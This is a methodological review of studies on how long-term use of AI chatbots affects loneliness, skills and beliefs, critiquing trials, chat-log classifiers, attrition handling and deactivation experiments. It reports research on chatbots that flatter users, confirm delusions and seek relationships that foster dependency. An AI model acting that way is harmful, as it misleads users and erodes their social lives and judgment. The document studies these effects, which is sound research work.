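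Random assignment helps only if both groups reinterpret the scale in the same way. Ageing and the news might change how everyone interprets it, but only people with chatbots are likely to start counting a chatbot as company. A trial should therefore test measurement invariance between its groups as well as over time.

### Skills

The main measure of skill is performance on a test taken without an assistant. Researchers should supervise this test or block access to assistants, because heavy users might otherwise be the most likely to cheat, which would hide any loss of skill. A second test, taken with the assistant, shows what people can do in their normal working conditions, which could improve even as their unaided performance declines.

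Repeated tests produce practice effects, where people improve because they remember the questions or know the format. In an invented example, programming students with a coding assistant go from 70 to 74 over six months, while students without one, who take the same tests on the same days, go from 70 to 77. The assistant has reduced the first group's gain by three points, even though their scores rose. Besides including a comparison group, researchers can write several versions of the test and randomise their order, because the versions are rarely equally difficult. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* randomised the order of its questionnaires and of the items within them at each survey. This prevents a fixed order from influencing the answers but doesn't stop people from becoming familiar with the questions.

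A delayed test measures what people retain after days or weeks without further help. It is especially useful for studying learning, since a student may remember an assistant's explanation at the end of a session but forget it within a month. For skills people already had, a poor result may only mean that they are rusty. Retesting them after a few hours of practice would help distinguish rustiness from a deeper loss.

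Asking people how competent they feel is a poor substitute for testing them. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and observation. Many felt more capable. One business owner said she had gone from fulfilling 60% of her potential to more than 80%. Some of the same people worried that they were losing the ability to think for themselves, and one described having to resist asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. The researchers didn't test anyone's skills, and they warn that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting ability. Milton and colleagues surveyed young adults, some of whom also felt that their skills were fading, but this would need a test to confirm. Asking people to predict their score before an unaided test would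 measure the gap between their perceived and actual skill, and repeating this would show whether the gap grows with use.

### Beliefs

Agreement is how far a person accepts a statement, confidence is how sure they are, and accuracy is whether they are right. An assistant can affect these separately. For example, a user might rate two statements, one true and one false, as each 60% likely to be true, then rate both at 90% after months of reassuring chats. The Brier score measures accuracy as (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. The user's average score worsens from 0.26 to 0.41, but the chats would look helpful if researchers measured only confidence.

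Repetition distorts these measures too. People may look up the answer after the first survey, or repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent. Drawing different questions from a large pool each time reduces both problems, as does mixing the important questions with unrelated ones. The correct answers also must not change during the study, which rules out many questions about current affairs.

Moral and political questions often have no agreed answer, so a study can measure how much people's opinions change but not whether they become more accurate. Many private beliefs are just as hard to check. If Nora becomes convinced that a colleague dislikes her, the researcher can't look up the truth. Asking the colleague might help, but few studies could do this routinely.

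### People who know they are being studied

Participants may change their behaviour or answers because someone is watching. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who know researchers are logging their chats may use a chatbot differently from people using it for their own purposes. Someone embarrassed about confiding in software might also under-report it. Researchers can reduce these effects by letting participants answer privately and not telling them the expected result.

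Answering survey questions can change how people feel or behave. A weekly survey about loneliness might prompt a participant to ring an old friend. If both groups in a trial take the same surveys, much of this effect cancels out when researchers compare them, but the result may not apply to people who don't think about their loneliness every week. To check how much the surveys matter, researchers can randomly choose some participants to survey only at the beginning and end, then compare their final answers with everyone else's.

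### Chat logs and classifiers

Chat logs let researchers study ordinary use without a survey. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, used language models to rate 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowerment. It defines disempowerment as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that are not really one's own, or acting against one's own values. Losing a skill counts only if it leads to one of these.

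Researchers can seldom tell from a chat what a person truly values, so the study mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe". A conversation had severe potential for distorting beliefs if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion and the user hardly questioned it. Conversations with this rating made up 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary, the severe rates were about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. The study also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. It found these signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgments.

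To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model gave the same rating 74% of the time. It was within one level 96% of the time, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always chose "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases. Fifty conversations are too few to establish how often the model raises false alarms, which matters a lot when the events are rare. If the procedure wrongly rated just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would produce about 750 false alarms, out of roughly 1,140 conversations rated severe for distorted beliefs. The procedure probably also misses some harm, because people can come to harm without mentioning it in the chat. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not high-precision estimates.

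Even perfect ratings would not measure a change in a person. The study didn't measure what users believed beforehand, so someone whose delusion Claude confirmed may have already held it just as firmly. It also didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so the data can't show how the risk was distributed among them. If every conversation carried the same independent 0.076% risk, someone who had three conversations a day would have a 57% chance of at least one severe case within a year. If a small group of users accounted for most of the cases, the chance for everyone else would be far lower. Knowing the distribution still wouldn't show how anyone's beliefs had changed or what they would have been without Claude.

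User ratings don't fill this gap. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

In the same sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says it can't determine why. Different people may have been giving feedback, or users may have become more comfortable discussing their problems. The second explanation resembles response shift, since users with the same distress would reveal more of it in the text.

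Classifiers can also mislead when researchers apply them to new data. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three outside groups write questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, and its analysis tool had Claude answer each question for every conversation. The results were sensitive to the wording of the questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. One group, the evaluation organisation METR, compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks would take with known completion times and found that the two were correlated. This check is useful, but it would not detect estimates that were always double the true time.

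Some researchers use models to estimate a person's score on a psychological scale from what the person writes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that without proper validation, such scores are only weak approximations that may not hold in other contexts. They also point out that ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while ten spread over ten weeks may be a sign of something more serious. Nora's score would depend on what she uses the chatbot for. If she wrote to it about loneliness all spring and only about recipes from September, she would appear to have recovered. To find out whether such scores can track change, researchers could ask some users to fill in the UCLA scale every few months and check whether the two measures rise and fall together within the same person.

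## Trials that assign people to an assistant for several weeks

Researchers have run several trials in which people talk to an assigned chatbot repeatedly over five days to five weeks. They recruit adults, usually through an online panel that pays participants, such as Prolific, and ask questions to measure loneliness or another outcome they expect to change. A computer then randomly assigns each person, once, to a condition. Participants use their chatbot on a set schedule, such as ten minutes a day, and answer the same questions again at the end.

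Random assignment makes the final comparison fair even without the first measurement, but the first measurement makes the estimate more precise. The usual analysis fits

Y₁ = α + βZ + γY₀ + ε

where Y₀ and Y₁ are a person's first and last scores, Z is 1 in one condition and 0 in the other, and β estimates the intention-to-treat effect. If first and last scores have a correlation of ρ, including Y₀ multiplies the unexplained variance by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.8 that is 0.36, so a trial with 360 people is about as precise as one with 1,000 people that measured them only at the end.

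### Assigned and voluntary use

In one of the larger trials of this kind, Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, which produced more than 300,000 messages. They assigned each person one mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal), making nine conditions of about 109 people each. The personal and non-personal groups got a new starting prompt each day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

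The revised paper, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of the assigned mode or type of conversation on these outcomes, although the conversations differed between conditions. This null result is somewhat informative because each mode had about 327 people. If first and last loneliness scores had a correlation of 0.8, the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two modes on the four-point scale. It was less able to detect an effect specific to one of the nine combinations of mode and conversation type.

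Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* points out that everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the same changes might have happened without one.

People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This finding attracted more attention, but the comparison is observational because participants were assigned a minimum of five minutes a day and chose for themselves how much longer to continue.

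An invented example shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose 1,000 people begin equally lonely and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. During the month, 200 of them have a bad time for unrelated reasons and finish with a loneliness score of 2.6, while the other 800 finish at 2.1. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second use the chatbot heavily, the 280 heavy users average 2.31 and the 720 light users 2.16. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not change this difference, since everyone started at the same level. To correct the error, the researcher would need to know who had a bad month and when it began.

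The first version of the paper, from March 2025, mixed the two kinds of evidence. It reported that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. People were randomly assigned to voice or text, but comparing the two among heavy users is not a randomised comparison, because people's level of use was determined after assignment and may have depended on it. For example, people can type on a crowded bus, whereas long spoken conversations are easier for someone who is often at home alone. Heavy voice users might therefore have been lonelier than heavy text users, which would make voice look worse at high use even if it did no harm.

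Heavy use could still be making people lonelier, which would also produce this association. To find out, a trial would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by asking one group to use the assistant for five minutes a day and another for forty, and then compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not they kept to their assigned time.

### A dose-response curve for warmth

Kirk and colleagues randomised how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, rather than how much people used it. They trained a steering vector, v, on pairs of replies in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They added λv to the activations at one middle layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. The five strengths were λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and negative values make it colder and more formal. Users can't easily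 change a steered model's style by asking. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through, strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while models given only written instructions shifted by about four points.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 people, of whom 1,996 had at least one session, with about 400 users at each strength. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model had access to earlier chats.

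Participants rated relationship-seeking models 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, averaged over the month (95% interval 5.4 to 9.5). Engagement, attachment, the sense of the model as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate strength of relationship-seeking, λ = 0.5. The study tested only five strengths, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models on relationship-seeking, and the typical 2025 release corresponded to λ = 0.28, not far below the strength that users found most engaging.

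The engagement advantage fell from 11 points to 4 because ratings of relationship-seeking models dropped by 0.17 points a session while ratings of relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. The two changes contributed about equally, and together they narrowed the gap by about 7 points over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth.

The researchers measured separation distress, a sign of attachment, by asking participants each Friday to rate the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Relationship-seeking models raised ratings by 6.0 points on average. Ratings also rose by 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and faster with relationship-seeking models, even as participants came to feel less understood by the AI.

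Most of the growth came in the final week, when the wording of the statement changed. On the first three Fridays it described a weekend without the chatbot, and on the fourth it described losing the chatbot permanently. A person whose attachment hadn't changed might well give a higher rating on the last Friday. This doesn't affect the 6-point difference between the models, since both groups answered the same question on the same days. The steeper growth is less certain, because the prospect of permanent loss may bring out differences in attachment that had existed since the second week.

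The researchers also tested whether people would act on their feelings by letting them choose, at the end, between leaving at once and spending extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. Forty-four percent said goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking models but was also elevated for the coldest ones, and the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was not significant.

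The researchers fitted each person's trends in liking the model and in separation distress. In 23% of people, liking fell while distress rose, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The classification uses only the direction of the two trends, so someone whose liking fell very slightly counts the same as someone with a serious problem. Average liking fell for warm models and rose for cold ones, so some difference in how many people showed the pattern was almost certain to appear.

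Wellbeing did not improve. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was zero for emotional health, as reported earlier, and 0.04 standard deviations for social health, which combines loneliness and social connectedness (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough that even a modest average effect over four weeks is unlikely. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

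A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them about a month later. The researchers did not randomise people between the two trials, but they randomised the model's warmth within each, so both trials give a fair estimate of the effect of warmth. After a month of sessions, relationship-seeking models raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points. In the single-session trial, the estimate was 1.3 points and not significant. Beliefs that AI is actually conscious followed the same pattern, with estimates of 4.9 points after a month of sessions and 0.9 points after one session.

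These effects may build up with repetition, but the timing of the surveys could also explain the difference. People in the main trial answered on the day of their last conversation, while the single-session group answered weeks after their only one. A single session might have a five-point effect that fades within the month. Surveying some of the single-session group on the day of their session, and some of the daily users a month after they finished, would distinguish accumulation from fading.

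### What the comparison group does

Everyone in both of these trials used a chatbot, so neither could estimate the effect of using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* came closer by assigning 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game group after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three.

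With 155 people finishing, a simple comparison of the groups would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. That is several times larger than any difference between warm and cold models compatible with the results of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so "no significant effect" is much weaker evidence here that the effect is small or absent.

The paper puts more emphasis on a correlation within the Replika group, where people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their social lives (ρ = 0.52). However, the trial didn't assign people to see it that way, and a weaker version of the same correlation appeared among people who played word games (ρ = 0.33). Some participants may simply give high ratings to everything.

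In a larger trial, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomised about 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no assigned activity (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, so that agreement could do harm. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which tends to flatter by default, so a second pass removed validating language from the neutral version's replies.

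People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Their preference for advice from friends and family over the AI was also 0.37 points weaker. This difference appeared in the first week and persisted, which looks more like a quick shift than a gradual one. People did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group.

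Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 41% of the drop in satisfaction to a narrowing gap between how well people felt understood by the AI and by humans. The evidence for that figure is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself, because the trial randomised the chatbot but not how well understood people felt. People who were becoming unhappy with their friends for other reasons would probably report both a narrower gap and lower satisfaction.

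Both main results also compare one chatbot with another. People in the no-AI group completed only the first and last surveys, so they provide no week-by-week comparison. They also had no task, so if they ended the study in a different state from the chatbot users, the cause could be the AI or reflecting on a personal dilemma four times a week. A group that wrote about the same dilemmas in a diary would help separate these two explanations.

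A third option is to let the comparison group carry on as usual. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked one group to have emotional and social conversations with an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. The other group used the internet and AI as they normally did. Eighty-nine people in the first group and sixty in the second completed the study. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group, and perceived empathy by 26.

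The analysis used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. This removes any trend that affects both groups equally, such as news about AI, provided both groups answer the same question. In this trial they answered slightly different questions, because the active group rated its assigned chatbot and the comparison group rated AI agents in general. Someone who has spent five weeks confiding in one product may feel attached to it without changing their view of others.

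The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues illustrates a different problem with comparisons. After the first session, people in both personalised conditions were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people with the plain version. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations for the version with memory and 0.41 for the version with a profile. But at that point the memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on and differed from the plain version only in its instructions on how to personalise, so those instructions, or chance, must account for the early gap. By the fifth day the gap had narrowed considerably.

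### A few hours of prescribed use

| Trial | People | Length | Prescribed use | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | At least 5 minutes a day | Text or voice; type of conversation |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | 5–10 minutes each weekday | Strength of relationship-seeking; topic; memory |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 | 3 weeks | At least 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games |
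| Ibrahim and colleagues | About 1,400 | 3 weeks | 12 conversations | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot |
| Chandra and colleagues | 149 finished | 5 weeks | At least 10 minutes a day | Assigned chatbot or usual internet and AI use |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 analysed | 5 days | 15–20 minutes a day | No personalisation, memory or a profile |

In the trials that set a daily time, the required use totals about one to six hours. A person who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening exceeds that within a week. The trials therefore provide some evidence about light, regular use by people who are paid to take part, but much less about the habits that cause most concern. Deactivation experiments, which pay existing users to stop, come closer to studying those habits.

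Fixing the schedule has the advantage of giving everyone a similar amount of exposure whatever their mood, but it also prevents a chatbot from affecting people by changing how much they use it. Outside a trial, a warmer chatbot might do harm mainly because people spend more time with it and less with their friends. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warm and cold models had the same number of sessions, so the absence of an effect on wellbeing applies only to warmth at a fixed amount of use. The rise in people's intention to seek AI companionship suggests that the effects of warmth through increased use are worth studying.

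The comparison groups are also not entirely free of AI, because researchers can't easily stop people from using a chatbot at home. A third of the people in the four-week steering trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, most of them through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. The word-game players and the no-AI group presumably included such people too. These trials therefore estimate the effect of adding prescribed sessions to people's existing AI use. The longest-running group without an assigned chatbot lasted five weeks, and its members used AI as usual, so any claim about effects over a year is an extrapolation.

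### When participants leave

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial, but they can stop being comparable if people drop out. For example, a trial might have 100 people in each group, all of whom would score 40 on a loneliness scale without a chatbot. If the chatbot raises loneliness by 20 points in 15 people and does nothing to the other 85, the true average effect is 3 points. But if those 15 people get fed up and quit, everyone who finishes scores 40, and the chatbot appears to have no effect on loneliness.

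Suppose 15 people leave the control group as well, because they are bored. Both groups have now lost 15%, but the estimate is still wrong by the full 3 points. Researchers often report that attrition did not differ between conditions, as Kirk and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues do. This is mildly reassuring, but bias depends on who left and why, and equal numbers can leave for different reasons.

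Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of participants who had at least one session, and Akbulut and colleagues kept 90% over five days. Chandra and colleagues lost 25%, which they attributed partly to paying people for each part of the study instead of reserving some of the money for those who finished. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people with a chatbot did not complete all twelve sessions, while 10% of the no-AI group did not complete its two surveys. The paper reports no significant difference across conditions, but its figures (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36) fit a comparison of three groups, so the test presumably covers only the three chatbots. If the four groups were about equal in size, a gap this large between the chatbot and no-AI groups would be unlikely to arise by chance.

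That analysis kept people with incomplete data by assuming their answers were missing at random, meaning that, given everything recorded about a person, whether they left is unrelated to the answers they would have given. This assumption is similar to exchangeability and fails in the same way, when something unrecorded affects both. For example, if someone quits the day after a chatbot's advice ruins a friendship, their earlier answers won't reflect it.

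Bounds show how much difference the missing people could make without assuming anything about why they left. If a fraction p of a group finishes with average score m, and those who left would have averaged u, the whole group's average is

pm + (1 − p)u

The researcher knows p and m but not u. Because the scale limits u, putting the lowest and highest possible values of u into the formula gives the range in which the true average must lie.

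In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 12 of the 90 people assigned to Replika dropped out, as did 16 of the 93 assigned to word games. The analysis covered only those who finished. Loneliness scores could run from 0 to 60. Suppose, as an invented figure, that finishers in both groups averaged 25, so that the estimated effect is zero. Replika looks worst if all 12 who left it would have scored 60 and all 16 who left the games would have scored 0:

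(78 × 25 + 12 × 60)/90 − (77 × 25 + 16 × 0)/93 = 29.7 − 20.7 = 9.0

Swapping the extremes gives −9.4. So the trial's data would be compatible with an average effect anywhere from 9.4 points less loneliness to 9.0 points more, before allowing for chance. The width of this range, 18.3 points, is the length of the scale multiplied by the sum of the two dropout rates, 60 × (0.133 + 0.172), so it doesn't depend on the invented average.

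The 12 people were almost certainly not all as lonely as the scale allows, so researchers usually add a milder assumption. If those who left would have averaged within 5 points of those who stayed, the range shrinks to about 1.5 points either side of zero. Readers can then judge whether the 5-point limit is wide enough.

Reversing the calculation shows how unusual the missing people would have to be to overturn a result. A rough check on the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues treats the 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction as a difference between finishers and assumes that 15.7% of each group is missing. For the true effect to be zero, people who left the sycophantic chatbot would have to be more satisfied than people who left the neutral one by 0.843 × 0.19 / 0.157, or about 1 point on the seven-point scale. A difference that large is possible, but it is about five times the observed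 difference and in the opposite direction.

Attrition is a bigger problem in longer trials. If 9% of participants left every four weeks, only about 30% would remain after a year. The real figure might be better, since the least committed tend to leave first. In the Replika trial, 25 of the 28 people who dropped out had left by the second week's survey. Researchers' own rules also cause some attrition. The Replika researchers warned participants that they might have to leave if they did their daily task on fewer than four days in a week, and Akbulut and colleagues removed anyone who missed a session. Someone who stops using a chatbot can still answer a survey, and estimating the intention-to-treat effect requires that answer. A year-long trial would do better to let people give up the chatbot and pay them to keep answering the surveys.

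## Experiments that take the assistant away

In deactivation experiments, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using the assistant for a time. This lets researchers study habits that people formed on their own over months or years.

### Precedents from social media

Researchers first used this design to study social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues studied 2,897 Facebook users and had some of them deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends, and their subjective wellbeing improved. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and still used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

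Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran two much larger experiments, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* and published in a journal in 2026. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Because the comparison group also took a short break, everyone knew they were in a deactivation study. This made the two groups less likely to drop out at different rates, or to answer differently because they had guessed the study's purpose.

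Giving up Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041, after rescaling for people who logged back in. The Instagram result was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes. The Facebook effect would move a person from the middle of the distribution to just above the 52nd percentile. Seven earlier, smaller experiments on giving up social media found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations.

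Phone data from some participants showed that deactivating Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes, and that people who gave up Instagram replaced all of that time with other apps. The estimates therefore mostly compare using one app with using others.

Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if they had run no experiment. They compared people with different levels of use, adjusting for recorded characteristics, and separately tracked changes within each person. Both methods gave estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a reason to be cautious about similar analyses of AI use.

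### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to 625 ChatGPT users in the United States between May and July 2026. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

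About 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

| Outcome | Effect of the two-week break, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | 0.18 | 0.019 |
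| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Daily reports: number of social interactions | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Daily reports: time spent socialising | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Daily reports: time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |

A drop of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The average difference in time spent socialising was not significant, but it grew significantly over the two weeks. The estimate for loneliness was larger at follow-up, but both estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect grew.

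The break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing, but the result doesn't rule out an effect as small as Facebook's. At follow-up, the estimate for emotional state was 0.076 (p = 0.294), which implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.22.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces human contact even when people use it for practical tasks, because they no longer ask a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When participants in the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the responses mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 18.8% described seeking more interaction in general, and 42.3% reported little or no change. An exploratory analysis linked more socialising after one week to lower loneliness at the end, but this evidence is weaker because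 the experiment did not randomise socialising.

### Who stayed and what they reported

The most serious weakness is that more people dropped out of the one-day group, where 74.3% completed the final survey, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI and the one-day group only $5.71, which may have made the two-week group more committed to the study. People who were unusually sociable during those two weeks might have had little time for surveys. If they kept answering in the two-week group but dropped out of the one-day group, the break would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

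Zhao and colleagues handled dropout in two ways. Their main analysis included the incomplete data of people who left, assuming that their missing answers were missing at random. A second analysis gave extra weight to finishers who resembled the people who left, and its estimates were similar in size and direction. The second analysis compared the first and final surveys, as preregistered, whereas the main analysis departed from that plan by using every survey. The similar estimates therefore also make it less likely that the result depends on the change of plan. But both approaches fail if people left for reasons that the data don't capture, such as the sociable fortnight.

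The Facebook and Instagram researchers used a stricter check called Lee bounds. They removed people from the group with more finishers until the completion rates matched, once by removing the highest scorers and once by removing the lowest. The two results give a range for the effect on people who would have finished in either group, provided that assignment to the longer break never made anyone less likely to finish. The gap in completion was only about two percentage points, and the range for the Facebook index excluded zero.

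For the AI study, the same method would discard about 14% of the finishers in the two-week group. Removing that share from one end of a normal distribution shifts its mean by 0.25 standard deviations. Adjusting for first scores reduces the shift to about 0.15 if they correlate at 0.8 with final scores. On these assumptions, the effect on loneliness could be from −0.25 to 0.05, before allowing for chance. The effect could therefore be zero, but only if the extra finishers were quite unusual.

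The statistical evidence is also modest. The researchers preregistered loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses and did not correct for testing both. The simplest correction would double the p-value for loneliness to 0.056. Corrected p-values were 0.037 for both social support and in-person interaction, and 0.047 for loneliness at follow-up. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, points out that the researchers planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.30. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than planned, but only estimates beyond about 0.09 could reach significance. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate would exaggerate it. This is a concern because the largest social media experiments found smaller effects than most earlier ones.

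Imperfect compliance probably made the effect look smaller. Among participants who finished, 81.4% of the two-week group and 91.6% of the one-day group kept fully to their assigned break. The software could not detect use of Claude or Gemini on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it.

Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness and social contact. People who had given up AI for two weeks might expect to feel better, or want the effort to have been worthwhile. Their reported emotional state did not change, which is some evidence that they were not giving rosier answers in general. However, at follow-up the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group (by 0.43 standard deviations), while usage data from the 326 people who shared it showed no significant difference. Those data are noisy and cover only ChatGPT,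 but people may have overstated how much they had changed.

This also makes the lasting drop in loneliness harder to interpret. If current AI use makes people lonely, their loneliness should return when they go back to their old habits. The drop may have lasted because people really did use AI less after the break, or because they kept up the contacts they had revived during it. Biased reporting or attrition could also explain the result.

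Finally, the results apply to people willing to stop for $40 a week. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 1,250 met all their criteria. Someone who depends on an assistant for work, or confides in one every night, might refuse that offer, and a break could affect them very differently. This problem was worse in the social media experiments, where fewer than 1% of the people invited took part.

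### Older accounts and heavier use

Loneliness fell more among people who had had their ChatGPT accounts for longer (interaction −0.109, p = 0.021), but the drop was unrelated to how much time they spent on AI each day (0.002, p = 0.965). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more deeply integrated into people's routines over time, so a break changes more of what they do. For example, someone who at first asked ChatGPT only about spreadsheets might, by their third year, also ask it questions they used to ask their sister. If so, the effect of use accumulates.

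Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of a break's effect among people with old accounts and among people with new ones. But nobody randomised the age of the accounts, so something else about early adopters could explain the difference between the two groups' effects. In an invented example, a break lowers loneliness by 0.15 standard deviations in students and 0.05 in retired people, however long they have used AI. If students make up 70% of people with old accounts and 30% of those with new ones, and everyone else is retired, the average reductions are 0.12 and 0.08. The break then appears to have a larger effect because the accounts are older, although length of use doesn't change its effect.

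Something like the healthy worker survivor effect could instead hide some accumulation of effects, if the early users who were least suited to ChatGPT had stopped using it before the study began.

If the effect depended simply on total hours of use, both the age of the account and daily use should matter, which is hard to reconcile with the result for daily time. Allcott and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between heavier and lighter users of Facebook or Instagram, even though stopping was a bigger change for the heavier users. But people in the AI study estimated their own daily time, and errors in such estimates tend to hide a relationship. An hour spent debugging code may also displace less human contact than five minutes spent asking for advice.

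### Why stopping is not starting in reverse

A break from the assistant can itself affect how people work. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to work for four days without large language models and keep a diary. The participants felt frustrated, underestimated how long tasks would take, and accepted lower standards in their writing. One postponed work until the study was over. Measuring output over only those four days would count postponed work as lost, and so overstate the assistant's contribution.

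People may also have lost, or never formed, the habits that would replace the assistant. One of the ten participants had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. Some hesitated to ask other people for help because they thought it would be a burden, but the break pushed participants to ask, and some found this more useful than AI. This fits the idea that assistants displace contact with other people, but Oh and colleagues had no comparison group and chose participants who scored high on a dependence scale.

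Changes that outlast the break cause the opposite error. Suppose Nora's old friends stopped ringing during the year because she seldom answered. Two weeks without the chatbot in December would not bring them back, so an experiment would miss that part of the effect. The experiment detects only changes that reverse before the last survey, and these may be a small share of the effect of several years of use.

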